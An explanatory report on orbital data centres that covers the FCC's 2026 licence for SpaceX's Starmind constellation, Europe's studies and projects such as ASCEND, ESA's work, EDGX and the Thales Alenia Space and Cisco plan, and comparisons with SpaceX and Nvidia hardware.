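# Should Europe build data centres in orbit? The European debate after the US authorization of SpaceX's Starmind

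## What did the United States authorize, and what is Europe debating?

An orbital data centre is one or more solar-powered satellites whose main purpose is to store data or run computations for users. Companies in the United States, China and Europe want to build them, mostly for artificial intelligence (AI), because it is hard to get enough electricity, land and cooling for new data centres on the ground. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites' use of radio spectrum, authorized SpaceX to deploy up to one million of these satellites. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, would run them as a single system, or constellation, called Starmind.

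In early 2026 the European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). At full size, Starmind would have about 59 times as many. None of its satellites were in orbit when the US authorized it. Europeans had already been discussing orbital data centres of their own for several years, and the US decision made that discussion more urgent.

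### How an orbital data centre works

A data centre on the ground is a building full of computer chips, with a power line and a cooling system. In orbit, the same kind of chips sit inside a spacecraft, which has no power line and no air or water around it to carry heat away.

Solar panels supply the electricity. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it, and clouds never block it. But a satellite in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km above the ground) can spend more than a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. To avoid this, designers use a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that keeps a fixed angle to the Sun. In the "dawn-dusk" version, the satellite crosses the equator at 6 in the morning and 6 in the evening local time (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). It follows the line between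 day and night and stays in sunlight almost all the time. The remaining shadow occurs in one season of the year and shrinks as the satellite flies higher, which is one reason to use higher orbits.

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat, which the satellite has to release through radiators, panels that emit infrared light. Orbital data centres need no cooling water, which Smith attributes to the cold of space, but cooling them is still difficult. On the ground, moving air or water carries heat away from the chips. A vacuum contains neither, so it insulates the satellite like the gap in a thermos flask, and emitting infrared light is the only practical way to release the heat. This takes a lot of surface, and the radiators and solar panels together make the spacecraft very large. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*,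 puts the Starmind satellites at 70 to 75 metres, about the length of a jumbo jet.

The last main part is the laser link, a beam of light that carries data between satellites, or between a satellite and the ground.

Suppose someone in Lyon types a question to a chatbot that runs on Starmind. The question travels over the internet to a ground station, or goes straight to a rooftop dish if the user subscribes to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite broadband service. A radio signal carries it up to a Starlink satellite, and lasers then relay it, perhaps through several other satellites, to a Starmind satellite that holds a copy of the AI model. The chips there run the model, and the answer returns the same way. SpaceX's application describes the middle of this route. According to the FCC's notice of the filing, the Starmind satellites would rely mainly on lasers to communicate with one another and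 with Starlink. The Starlink connection matters because the FCC lets Starmind use its own radio only as a backup. SpaceX could also aim a laser straight at the ground, but clouds block it.

Distance adds little delay for this sort of work. Light covers the 500 to 1,002 km between the ground and the authorized orbits in about 2 to 3 milliseconds, and even an indirect route through several satellites adds only tens of milliseconds. A chatbot, by comparison, may take seconds to write a long answer. A typed question and its answer also come to only a few kilobytes. The model is far bigger, but SpaceX would have to send it up only once for each version.

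### Two uses under one name

People apply the name "orbital data centre" to two activities that share a good deal of hardware and very little economic logic.

One is edge computing in orbit, which means processing data on or near the satellite that collected it, so that less has to be sent to the ground. For example, a radar satellite looking for ships off the coast of Portugal can produce images of several gigabytes each, but a satellite in low orbit can contact any given ground station for only about ten minutes per pass. If a computer on board can find the ships, the satellite needs to send down only a list of positions, and a coastguard may have it within minutes instead of hours. The data are already in space, so it makes sense to process them there. The computer can be small, drawing tens or hundreds of watts, and the customer pays for speed.

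The other is general AI computing for users on Earth, as in the chatbot example. These users send their questions from the ground and receive the answers there, so computing in orbit saves no transmission. SpaceX's argument to the FCC was that orbital computing could ease the shortages of power, land and cooling that hold back AI on the ground, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). But users don't care where the chips are, so this kind of orbital computing has to match ground data centres on price. It also has to be enormous to make any difference to the electricity problem, because the largest AI data centres on the ground draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of a nuclear reactor.

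Starmind is a general AI computing project. Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026) quotes an FCC statement describing satellites that can "process massive amounts of data to be used back here on Earth".

Much of the debate depends on this difference, but speakers on both sides often fail to make it. A satellite that sorts its own photographs is good evidence for edge computing, but only weak evidence that anyone can run chatbots from orbit at a competitive price. It is also common to make the reverse mistake and treat doubts about the cost of a million satellites as an argument against a dozen that watch for forest fires. Some proposals fall in between. An operator that rents out its satellite's chips to other operators' satellites nearby is still doing edge computing, but as a service. A government that keeps a backup copy of its records in orbit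 has an orbital data centre that stores data but does hardly any computing, and will judge it more on security than on price.

### What the FCC granted

An orbital data centre needs an FCC licence because it has a radio. Smith explains that the agency assigns spectrum to commercial users so that they do not interfere with one another. It also reviews an applicant's plans for avoiding debris. It has no general power to decide whether a computing project in space is a good idea.

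SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026, and the FCC accepted the application for filing on 4 February. The FCC's notice includes a footnote on the Kardashev scale, a hypothetical ranking of civilizations by how much energy they use, because SpaceX mentioned it on the first page of its narrative. Scientific American found few details in the application about the satellites' size, specific orbits or cost.

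Staff at the FCC's Space Bureau made the decision under delegated authority, without a vote of the commissioners. EconoTimes quotes the formal result as "granted-in-part/deferred-in-part", with conditions. The bureau rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reports that Amazon had called Starmind "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The bureau approved the full number of satellites SpaceX requested because it found no limit on constellation size in the FCC's rules. It also ruled that the astronomers' concerns about the satellites' infrared brightness fell outside the scope of a radio licence.

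SpaceX asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km, but the FCC allowed only six shells, or bands of altitude, between 500 and 1,002 km. The bureau accepted SpaceX's plan for preventing debris only for satellites below 600 km. Four of the six shells lie above 600 km, Riley reports, and SpaceX must file a final debris plan as a modification of its licence before it puts satellites there. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) points out that SpaceX's own layout places nearly all the satellites above 600 km. Canales used to work for Viasat, one of the objectors, but the point follows from SpaceX's plan. For now, SpaceX has debris clearance for only a small part of its million satellites. Radar Digital's *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million AI satellites* (2026) reported that the FCC had found the debris commitments sufficient, but this is true only of the lower shells.

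The FCC deferred a decision on how SpaceX may dispose of some of its dead satellites. At 500 km, thin air drags a satellite down within years. At 1,000 km, the drag is so weak that a dead satellite can stay up for centuries unless its operator brings it down. Satellites must usually re-enter the atmosphere within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX wanted permission to move some of the higher ones into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, but the bureau put off the decision because the company had supplied too little information.

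Starmind may use two bands of microwave frequencies, 18.8 to 19.3 GHz for signals to the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 GHz for signals from it, but only for backup and emergency telemetry, tracking and command. These are the satellite's reports on its own condition, measurements of its position, and instructions from its controllers. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* adds that SpaceX must coordinate with other satellite operators in these bands, can claim no protection from their interference, and must stop transmitting at once if it causes them documented harmful interference. SpaceX had itself asked for unprotected use, which is workable because Starmind sends its users' data by laser. The FCC's February notice, however, listed a wider downlink band, starting at 18.3 GHz.

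The FCC sets deadlines to stop companies from holding unused frequencies that others want. Riley reports that Starmind has four, and that missing any of them would void the licence.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Average pace from the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | – |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | about 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | about 133,000 a year |
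| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

At the pace of the final two years, SpaceX would launch as many satellites every 25 days as were in orbit in early 2026. If it starts launching in late 2027, the average falls to about 77,000 a year, which is still more than four times the number in orbit in early 2026. SpaceX can also ask the FCC for more time or a smaller constellation, so the schedule is a poor forecast of how many satellites it will launch and when.

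The first deadline, one satellite in seven years, is very easy to meet. SpaceX also has no money at stake with the FCC. The agency has traditionally made satellite companies post a bond, which they lose if they fail to build, but Canales notes that new rules require none from systems outside a "processing round", in which the FCC considers rival applications for the same spectrum together. The licence lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works, so an early start leaves less time on the licence after the last deadline. If SpaceX certifies a satellite in late 2027, the term ends in late 2042, two years after that deadline.

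SpaceX can still refuse these terms until about 25 December 2026. Under the FCC's general rule on partial and conditional grants, an applicant that does not reject a grant in writing within 30 days is treated as having accepted it.

### What the licence does not show

The FCC gave SpaceX permission to operate a system if it can build one. Radar Digital reports that the decision did not cover economics, computing efficiency or heat management. The FCC also concluded that it did not have to carry out an environmental review. It did not check whether a satellite of this kind can run AI models reliably for years, or at what price.

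There was also no working system to check, since Musk says the first Starmind satellite could reach orbit in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest. EconoTimes notes that the order does not establish that any Starmind satellite is operating.

In its application, quoted by Scientific American, SpaceX predicted that orbit would soon be the cheapest place to do AI computing. But it warned investors that the plans are technically complex and unproven and may never become commercially viable, according to Satellite Today (2026), which cites Reuters. Neither statement is strong evidence. Companies write applications to persuade regulators, and they list even unlikely risks for investors because they can be penalized under securities law for leaving one out. Still, anyone who treats the licence as proof that orbital AI computing will be profitable is claiming more than SpaceX has promised its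 shareholders.

The licence also leaves room for competitors. Smith cites a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, compiled by the Secure World Foundation, a US organization that works on the sustainable use of space. Five of the companies are American and need FCC approval for their radio frequencies. Only SpaceX has it so far, and the FCC is still reviewing other applications.

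### The European question

Europe was discussing orbital data centres well before November 2026. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, which proposes EU laws and manages most EU spending, had put the subject on its agenda. The EU had also paid for a feasibility study called ASCEND, led by the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space, whose results came out in 2024. Think tanks were studying the question too, including the European Space Policy Institute (ESPI) in Vienna. The European Space Agency (ESA), which develops spacecraft and rockets with its member states' money, is a separate intergovernmental body that includes non-EU countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Norway. A European programme may therefore have to satisfy two institutions with different members and budgets. A week after the FCC's decision, Thales Alenia Space and the US network-equipment company Cisco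 announced a plan for a European system. Europeans now have to decide whether to put public money into orbital data centres, and into which kind. Supporters' main argument is digital sovereignty, the ability of Europe to run and control its essential computing without depending on foreign companies or governments. Europe already rents most of its cloud computing from American firms, and supporters fear that it will end up renting computing in orbit from SpaceX as well. Sceptics doubt that general AI computing in orbit will ever be profitable, or that Europe has the rockets to attempt it. A government could share all these doubts and still buy a few satellites that process Europe's own Earth-observation data in orbit.

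## What has Europe studied, flown and announced?

Europe's public work on orbital data centres goes back to a call for research proposals in 2021. By early December 2026 it had led to several studies, a few small computers in orbit that do edge computing, and one industrial plan for a larger system, but nothing larger than those computers had been built.

### ASCEND

ASCEND (Advanced Space Cloud for European Net zero emission and Data sovereignty) began as a climate project funded by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The partners answered the 2021 call before ChatGPT had made AI the usual reason for building data centres. Their proposal, which the EU published in *Data centres… in space*, an entry in its CORDIS database of research projects, is about "internet data centres" and does not mention AI.

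The ASCEND study took 16 months and cost €2 million, according to Latvia Space's *Space data centres*, a reprint of a Euronews report. Thales Alenia Space, owned 67% by Thales of France and 33% by Leonardo of Italy, coordinated the study and worked on the orbital systems with Airbus Defence and Space and the German space agency DLR. ArianeGroup, the maker of Europe's Ariane rockets, covered the launcher. Orange Business, CloudFerro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied cloud computing expertise, and the consultancy Carbone 4 and the Flemish research institute VITO compared the environmental effects. The €2 million, split among nine organizations, was enough for calculations and drawings, but the study put no hardware in orbit.

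The partners placed their data centre at about 1,400 km, well above the 1,002 km ceiling in Starmind's licence. A dawn-dusk orbit at that height never enters the Earth's shadow, which is probably why they chose it. The drawback is that dead spacecraft remain there as debris even longer than in Starmind's highest orbits, so every part of the data centre would need a reliable way out of its orbit at the end of its life. The data centre would also need fuel to hold its position, and Latvia Space notes that designers might have to find an alternative to rocket fuel.

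ASCEND's proposal called for solar power at the megawatt level. If the panels turn 30% of the sunlight into electricity, one megawatt takes about 2,500 square metres of them, a third of a football pitch. The structure would be too large to launch in one piece, so rockets would carry up modules and robots would join them in orbit. The partners expected to use technology from EROSS IOD, a robotic demonstration that Thales Alenia Space leads for the European Commission and that was due to make its first flight in 2026. SpaceX avoids assembly in orbit by launching complete satellites and connecting them with lasers. Thales Alenia Space's *ASCEND* describes high-speed optical internet connections as the system's only link with the Earth. Because clouds can block the signal, the operator would need ground stations in several places with different weather.

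Thales Alenia Space (2024) published the ASCEND results on 27 June 2024 and called them promising. It said ASCEND aimed to deploy one gigawatt before 2050. That is about 4% of the 23 gigawatts the company forecast for the data centre market in 2030. Damien Dumestier, who managed the study, told Euronews that the project would probably not be ready until 2036.

The company also said the results confirmed that the project was economically viable, with a return on investment of "several billion euros" by 2050. Its announcement did not give the investment required or the launch price assumed in the estimate. Investors can learn very little from the return alone, because €5 billion over 25 years would be excellent on an investment of €2 billion and poor on one of €50 billion.

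Most of the partners would also have something to sell if Europe went ahead. Kevin Restivo, who leads European data centre research at the property consultancy CBRE, had no such stake. He told Euronews that data centres in space were "a figment of the imagination more than reality right now", but still thought the research worthwhile, partly because it could help develop other technologies such as robotics and launchers.

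### What the launcher condition does to the climate claim

ASCEND's main selling point was lower emissions, but that depends on a rocket nobody has built. The partners concluded that to cut the carbon footprint of data processing significantly, Europe would need a launcher with a tenth of the emissions over its whole life cycle, including manufacture.

The reason is that the emissions occur at different times. A data centre on the ground causes most of its emissions through the electricity it uses each year. One in orbit runs on sunlight, so nearly all its emissions come from building and launching it. It emits less overall than one on the ground only if these emissions are smaller than those it avoids later.

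One kilowatt of chips running for ten years uses 87,600 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the recent EU average, that produces about 17.5 tonnes of emissions. To emit less, the orbital version has to stay below 17.5 tonnes for the launch and all the equipment a ground data centre doesn't need, such as large radiators. If it has to be replaced after five years because the chips have failed or become obsolete, the limit for each launch and its extra equipment is half that.

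Dumestier told Euronews that the team had found a solution with "a less impactful carbon footprint than on Earth". That claim depends on a future launcher, so it does not support the idea that moving data centres into orbit on existing rockets would help the climate. People who cite ASCEND for that idea leave out the launcher condition, which is the most important part of the result. The announcement also did not identify the rocket that the new launcher has to beat by a factor of ten, so outsiders can't easily check how far any particular design has to go.

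The condition also gets harder to meet as the grid gets cleaner. At 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same kilowatt on the ground causes only 4.4 tonnes of emissions over ten years, so a rocket that just met the condition before would have to be about four times cleaner. Nuclear power has already brought French electricity below 50 grams, and EU law requires the whole Union to reach net zero by 2050, the year by which ASCEND was to have its gigawatt in place. If Europe meets that target, ASCEND's carbon saving will largely disappear.

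A supporter could reply that clean electricity will stay scarce for a long time, so a data centre in orbit would leave more of it for heat pumps and steelworks. This is a better argument, but a one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses only 8.8 terawatt-hours, about a third of one percent of the EU's electricity consumption.

The case is also partly circular. Thales Alenia Space suggested that the benefits of orbital data centres could justify developing a large, reusable, "eco-designed" launcher, but the data centres don't have those benefits without the launcher. The partners judged such a rocket feasible based on ArianeGroup's work and PROTEIN, an earlier ESA feasibility study. But after talking to ArianeGroup and a German space company, Dumestier said a cleaner launcher was not yet feasible, though it could be in a few years.

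The proposal to the EU aimed to "demonstrate" that orbital data centres would substantially lower emissions. Thales Alenia Space later described the aim more neutrally, as assessing whether they would. The partners deserve credit for publishing the condition even though it weakened their case.

### ESA's studies of computing for other satellites

ESA started with edge computing. It wanted to know whether processing Earth-observation data in orbit would be worthwhile, and gave the contract to IBM Research Europe, with KP Labs, a Polish maker of satellite computers, as subcontractor.

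ESA's *Space-Based Data Centres* (2024) summarizes the work, which was deliberately speculative and aimed partly at early research on ideas more than ten years away. The team picked a set of uses, asked an advisory board from industry and universities to check the requirements, drew up a generic design, and then built a simulator in Microsoft Excel. Users enter forecasts for chips, solar panels, launches and so on, replacing any they disagree with, and the spreadsheet calculates trends in the cost and weight of a unit of computing in orbit.

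Under the team's assumptions, downloading raw data eventually costs more than processing it in orbit and sending down the results. The team wrote that large-scale computing in orbit would then no longer be optional for the satellite industry. ESA's summary gives no year for this. The result is plausible, because chips have improved faster than radio links for decades and the radio spectrum is limited. But it applies only to edge computing, and it doesn't show that the computer should be in a data centre, since a small processor on each satellite would also solve the problem.

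Many of the same people made the case for a shared data centre in *Deep Tech to Space* (Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), with researchers from the Polytechnic University of Turin and from Φ-lab, ESA's centre for new ideas in Earth observation. They argue that a satellite operator has to choose an on-board computer years before launch and size it for the busiest moments, so it stands idle much of the time and soon becomes outdated. If many satellites share computers in orbit, each satellite can carry less hardware, and the shared computers stay busy. Operators could also load new AI software onto them as it appears.

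Their design copies the layout of a data centre on the ground, where the basic unit is a "pod" of computers, storage and network equipment that can work by itself. In orbit, each satellite is one pod. Satellites in the same orbit form a ring, and each has laser links to the satellites in front and behind. These links hardly change, because the satellites keep their distance. Two more lasers on each satellite connect it to other rings, and these have to switch to different satellites as the rings cross.

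The example in the paper has 200 satellites in 20 rings, 600 km up. Their orbits reach 53 degrees north and south to cover most inhabited regions. The satellites would need batteries because they would not get the constant sunlight of a dawn-dusk orbit, but for this kind of work, being near the customers matters more.

In a simulation, a message took an average of 63 milliseconds to get from one satellite to another, with about eight hops on the way, and 122 milliseconds in the worst case. Stray light can interfere with a laser receiver that points within 30 degrees of the Sun, so in the simulation the link shuts down and the data take another route.

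A shared system might let satellites offload data much faster. A satellite that transmits to the ground at 200 megabits per second, within the range Weiss and colleagues give for satellites in sun-synchronous orbits, can send 15 gigabytes in a ten-minute pass. It may then have to wait hours for the next pass. A laser link at 100 gigabits per second, the speed they assume between their data-centre satellites, would move the same amount in 1.2 seconds. But the customer's satellite would need an equally fast laser terminal, which adds weight and cost.

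The study was a simulation, nothing was built, and the results support little beyond the geometry of the network. The 200-satellite layout was not chosen as the best one, and the paper leaves lost data, congestion and realistic traffic for later work.

### What Europe has in orbit

ESA's Φ-sat-2 is an Earth-observation satellite about the size of a shoebox, launched in 2024. SatNews (2026) describes it as a test bed for several AI applications that run on its own processors. The same article lists typical jobs for such computers, including spotting ships and wildfires, compressing images and discarding cloudy ones. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, so a satellite that recognizes them can avoid wasting much of its short contact with the ground.

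The Belgian start-up EDGX wants to sell computers of this sort to satellite operators. In August 2025 it raised €2.3 million, slightly more than ASCEND's budget. A fund linked to the Flemish research centre imec led the investment together with the Flanders Future Tech Fund, which the region's public investment company manages, as reported in Tech.eu's *Belgian spacetech EDGX raises €2.3M to bring edge computing to space* (2025). EDGX also signed a €1.1 million contract with a satellite operator before it had flown its product. The contract is better evidence of demand than a market forecast, though the sum is very small by the space industry's standards.

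EDGX planned its first flight for February 2026 but flew on 31 March. A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched its computer, Sterna, as a hosted payload, which is equipment carried on someone else's satellite. ESA supported the mission, according to ESA's *Off-the-shelf AI-powered data processing unit successfully launches aboard 16U satellite* (2026). In April, EDGX (2026) announced that it had two hosted payloads in orbit and said that Sterna used processors from Nvidia, the American chip company. This European product therefore depended on an American chip and an American rocket. EDGX could hardly have moved so quickly without them, but both matter when judging whether Sterna is a step towards digital sovereignty.

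Φ-sat-2 and Sterna show that European engineers can run AI software in orbit on a small power supply, but neither is an orbital data centre. A general-purpose data centre would need thousands or millions of times as much power and would have to get rid of the heat.

### ESA's programme and the private Space Clouds

ESA's next step is to connect such computers, an idea it calls Cognitive Cloud Computing in Space. It wants satellites to process their images and act on the results within minutes, instead of waiting hours for instructions from the ground. For example, one satellite might detect smoke over a forest and direct another with a sharper camera to look there.

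ESA's *From Space Data to Orbital Intelligence*, a June 2026 presentation, lists four activities. Two parallel studies are drawing up a ten-year technical plan and the requirements for a constellation on which ESA could run experiments. A third study covers the commercial side. In the fourth activity, a team is designing a "virtual constellation", a set of sensors in space and on the ground that would work together as one instrument. At the time of the presentation, ESA was still defining the experimental constellation, and none of the four activities had hardware in orbit.

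The presentation also shows how people mix up the two uses of orbital computing. As evidence of demand, ESA cites the $725 billion that large technology companies plan to spend on AI. Nearly all of this is for chips and buildings on the ground that serve users on the ground. The uses ESA names for its own programme are disaster alerts and ship surveillance, and AI spending doesn't measure the market for those. The same slides mention a satellite order worth about $2 billion for the German arms maker Rheinmetall and ICEYE, a Finnish company that operates radar satellites. This order is much more relevant, because a customer that spends this much on images has an obvious reason to want them sooner.

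ESA has also begun to examine larger data centres. In 2026 it awarded a contract under its Space Cloud programme to Edge Aerospace, a Luxembourg start-up, again for a study rather than a satellite. According to Payload's *ESA Taps Edge Aerospace for Space Cloud Contract*, the company will draw up an architecture, look for commercial, civil and defence uses, and study whether orbital computing can make money. Edge Aerospace told Payload that its first goal, and ESA's, was to find out whether orbital data centres make sense at all.

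The subject then rose quickly on ESA's agenda. ESA called orbital data centres a "new strategic domain" in its *Strategy Forum on Space-Based Data Centres*, an invitation to industry, investors and research organizations. The forum was due to take place on 12 and 13 November 2026 at ESTEC, ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands, well after SpaceX had applied to launch Starmind but about two weeks before the FCC authorized it.

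EU officials have also discussed orbital data centres. EU Space, an official EU website, reported two conclusions from a workshop on the subject. Participants wanted small demonstrations in orbit first, to produce the evidence that investors need. They also saw orbital computing as an addition to data centres on the ground and to the EU's AI strategy, not a replacement for either. This approach is much more modest than ASCEND's gigawatt, and it fits Europe's record better, since Europe has paid for several studies of orbital data centres but has not yet flown even a small one.

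Some companies are proceeding without a public programme. ReOrbit, a Finnish satellite maker, plans a system with Google Cloud called Space Cloud, which is unrelated to ESA's programme of the same name. According to Space Daily, one part would be a "sovereign" cloud for national security data, which ReOrbit would own and run in isolation from public networks. The other would be a commercial marketplace where customers buy Earth-observation data and have them processed in orbit. The satellites would also distribute encryption keys using quantum physics, a method designed to reveal eavesdroppers.

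A defence ministry that wants to keep data off foreign ground networks may accept a price per computation that would be far too high for a chatbot, and it would need much less computing. Security is therefore a more promising first market for a European company than general AI, provided the ministry trusts the supplier and its partners.

### The Thales Alenia Space and Cisco plan

On 2 December 2026, Thales Alenia Space and Cisco announced that they would develop what they call Europe's first secure, resilient and energy-efficient space computing infrastructure. Cisco is an American company, which has already become part of the argument over sovereignty.

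The plan by Cisco and Thales Alenia Space covers nearly everything people mean by computing in space. NeoTeo's *Cisco and Thales Alenia Space plan orbital computing* (2026) lists orbital data centres, AI processing in orbit and edge computing. Evertiq's *Cisco, Thales Alenia Space to design Europe’s orbital computing infrastructure* (2026) quotes the press release, which promises data centre services "for any use case across any industry". The emphasis may be narrower in practice, since ICTjournal's *Cisco et Thales Alenia Space veulent à leur tour traiter les données* (2026) gives the objective as processing part of the data satellites generate, which is edge computing.

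Thales Alenia Space will contribute its experience designing and building spacecraft, and Cisco will provide networking and security. The companies want the computers in orbit and on the ground to work as a single network, with common systems for connections, security, monitoring and control. Cisco's role makes sense in a design like Weiss and colleagues', where each satellite needs three kinds of router, one for its neighbours in the ring, one for the other rings, and one for customers and ground stations. Cisco's role would matter less in a system with one or two satellites.

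Thales Alenia Space had already agreed with Microsoft in 2022 to test a powerful computer on the International Space Station, together with Earth-observation sensors and software for climate research. Thales Alenia Space planned the demonstration for 2023 as an edge computing experiment with a fixed location and a specific task, both of which the plan with Cisco still lacks.

Thales Alenia Space aims to have a first computing capability in orbit by 2030, according to NeoTeo's summary of a Reuters report. The companies want the system to be fully operational in the early 2030s. Reuters also reported that it would run on solar power and that the companies were talking to possible customers among cloud providers, satellite operators and defence ministries. Satellite operators would mostly want edge computing, and ministries might want that or secure storage. Only the cloud providers would have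 much use for general computing, and they could get it more easily on the ground.

Neither Thales Alenia Space nor Cisco runs a large public cloud service. ICTjournal reports that they are looking for industrial and institutional partners to secure the system's long-term operation. In the space industry, "institutional" usually means public bodies, so the two companies probably hope that ESA, the EU or national governments will be customers or help to pay.

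Thales Alenia Space led ASCEND as well, but the new plan is much less specific.

| | ASCEND, results of 2024 | Thales Alenia Space and Cisco, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Lower emissions and data sovereignty | Secure, resilient and energy-efficient computing |
| First operation | Probably not before 2036 | By 2030 |
| Size | 1 gigawatt before 2050 | Not announced |
| Orbit | About 1,400 km | Not announced |
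| Launcher | New, with a tenth of the life-cycle emissions | Not announced |
| Chips | – | Not announced |
| Budget | €2 million for the study | Not announced |

The missing size is the most serious gap. The description would fit a single satellite with a one-kilowatt computer or a constellation a million times as powerful. Without a size, "fully operational" has no definite meaning, and nobody can estimate the cost or the number of launches. The partners recognize the main engineering problems, which are steady power, heating and cooling, radiation protection, and backup equipment, but NeoTeo points out that they have not yet announced detailed solutions.

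Two years before the announcement, the manager of ASCEND had expected to wait until 2036, and the announcement contains no technical advance that would explain moving the date forward six years to 2030. The simplest explanation is that the companies have something much smaller in mind for 2030, perhaps one or a few satellites that process data for other satellites. That would be achievable, because companies already fly the basic hardware, and it would be the sort of demonstration that the EU workshop asked for. But it would not be a European Starmind, and politicians should not present the project as one before the companies have said what they intend to build.

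### The planned merger

Thales Alenia Space may soon have different owners. On 23 October 2025, Airbus, Leonardo and Thales signed a memorandum of understanding to combine their space businesses. Airbus (2025) said the new company would have about 25,000 employees and annual sales of around €6.5 billion. Airbus would own 35%, and Leonardo and Thales 32.5% each. They hoped the company would start operating in 2027, if regulators approved.

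The merger had not taken effect when Thales Alenia Space and Cisco announced their plan, and Evertiq and ICTjournal still described Thales Alenia Space as a joint venture of Thales and Leonardo. If the merger goes ahead on schedule, the new company will take over the plan more than two years before the 2030 deadline, and its managers will have to decide how much of the company's money to put into it.

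Thales Alenia Space and Airbus Defence and Space worked on ASCEND as separate companies. If they merged, they could pool their engineers and would have more money to spend on a large project. But ESA or the EU could no longer make the two compete for an orbital data centre contract, and few other European firms would be able to build a large one. The agreement leaves out launchers, so the new company would have to buy launches from ArianeGroup or another supplier, as Thales Alenia Space does now.

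## How does Europe compare with the US companies and China?

Europe is behind the US companies and China, though how far behind depends on the measure. Thales Alenia Space and Cisco aim to have their first computing capability in orbit by 2030. SpaceX plans to launch its first Starmind satellite in 2027, Google has already flown a few of its AI chips, and a Chinese constellation has been running since May 2025. SpaceX, which has the largest licence, hasn't yet launched any of the satellites it covers, and China, which has the most computing satellites in orbit, has launched less than half a percent of those it plans.

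### SpaceX

Elon Musk presented the first Starmind satellite, AI1, in a 30-minute video in June 2026, three days before SpaceX's stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* argues that the timing was deliberate. SpaceX had a strong incentive to show investors its most ambitious figures that week. The figures are design targets, since no AI1 has flown yet.

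SpaceX describes a spacecraft 20 metres tall and 70 metres across, with chips that draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. That is about the most that the original solar arrays of the International Space Station could deliver. TechSpot (2026) compares one satellite to one AI server rack, a cabinet of chips about the size of a large refrigerator. A big data centre on the ground has thousands of these racks.

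The satellite also has to be very light. SpaceX gives a figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, so a 150-kilowatt satellite would weigh roughly two tonnes in total. Good solar arrays today deliver about 100 watts per kilogram, so the panels alone would weigh 1.5 tonnes, leaving about half a tonne for the chips, radiators, lasers, engines and structure. SpaceX presumably plans to use lighter panels, but it has yet to show them working at this size.

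The long-term goal is far bigger. When SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, Musk wrote of adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year by launching a million tons of satellites, with each ton supplying 100 kilowatts. AI1 would supply 70 kilowatts per ton, so the same goal would now take about 1.4 million tons a year. It would also take about 830,000 satellites a year, while the steepest of the FCC licence's deadlines requires 250,000. At that rate, SpaceX would use up the whole licence in a little over 14 months. Europeans who cite the 100 gigawatts as the competition they face are therefore citing an aspiration that goes beyond what SpaceX is currently licensed to launch.

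SpaceX's near-term plan is more plausible. The company is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, that it says could let it produce and launch thousands of AI satellites, starting as soon as late 2027. Two thousand of them would supply 240 megawatts, about a quarter of what one of the largest data centres on the ground uses. SpaceX has more experience mass-producing satellites than anyone else, having built most of the satellites now in orbit for its Starlink network. It also owns the rockets, the laser network and an AI business, xAI, that could be the first customer. No European company has all of these.

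### Nvidia's computer for Starmind

SpaceX says that AI1 can take chips from any supplier. Nvidia will supply the first chips, and SpaceX plans to make its own in a joint factory with Tesla. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that the first Starmind satellite would carry an adapted version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack it sells to ordinary data centres. It presented this version, called Kyber Galaxy, on 1 December, six days after the FCC's decision (Nvidia, 2026).

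Kyber Galaxy connects 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and 36 general-purpose processors so that they work as a single computer. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reports that Nvidia removed the cables to fit the computer into about a third of the usual space, and that it weighs about half a ton. Nvidia also had to adapt it for space. The computer has to recover when radiation flips bits in a chip's memory. Many ordinary materials give off gases in a vacuum, which can settle on lenses and panels, so Nvidia chose materials that give off little. Liquid carries heat from the chips to radiators that unfold after launch.

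Nvidia has not disclosed how much power the computer draws, which determines how large the solar panels and radiators have to be. Musk compared AI1's power to that of an earlier Nvidia rack, rated at 140 kilowatts, which is already more than the satellite's average of 120. A newer and faster rack is unlikely to need less. SpaceX will therefore probably have to run the chips below full speed much of the time, or build a satellite with more power than it has announced. TechSpot says the computer's half ton may not include the radiators and solar panels. If it doesn't, and AI1 used today's panels, the computer alone would take up the rest of the satellite's two tonnes.

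The schedule is also uncertain. ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026) reported in August that SpaceX and Nvidia planned to launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, a quarter later than Musk's earliest date, and expand in 2028. Nvidia's December release gives no firm delivery date and includes its usual warning that the company will offer such products when and if they become available.

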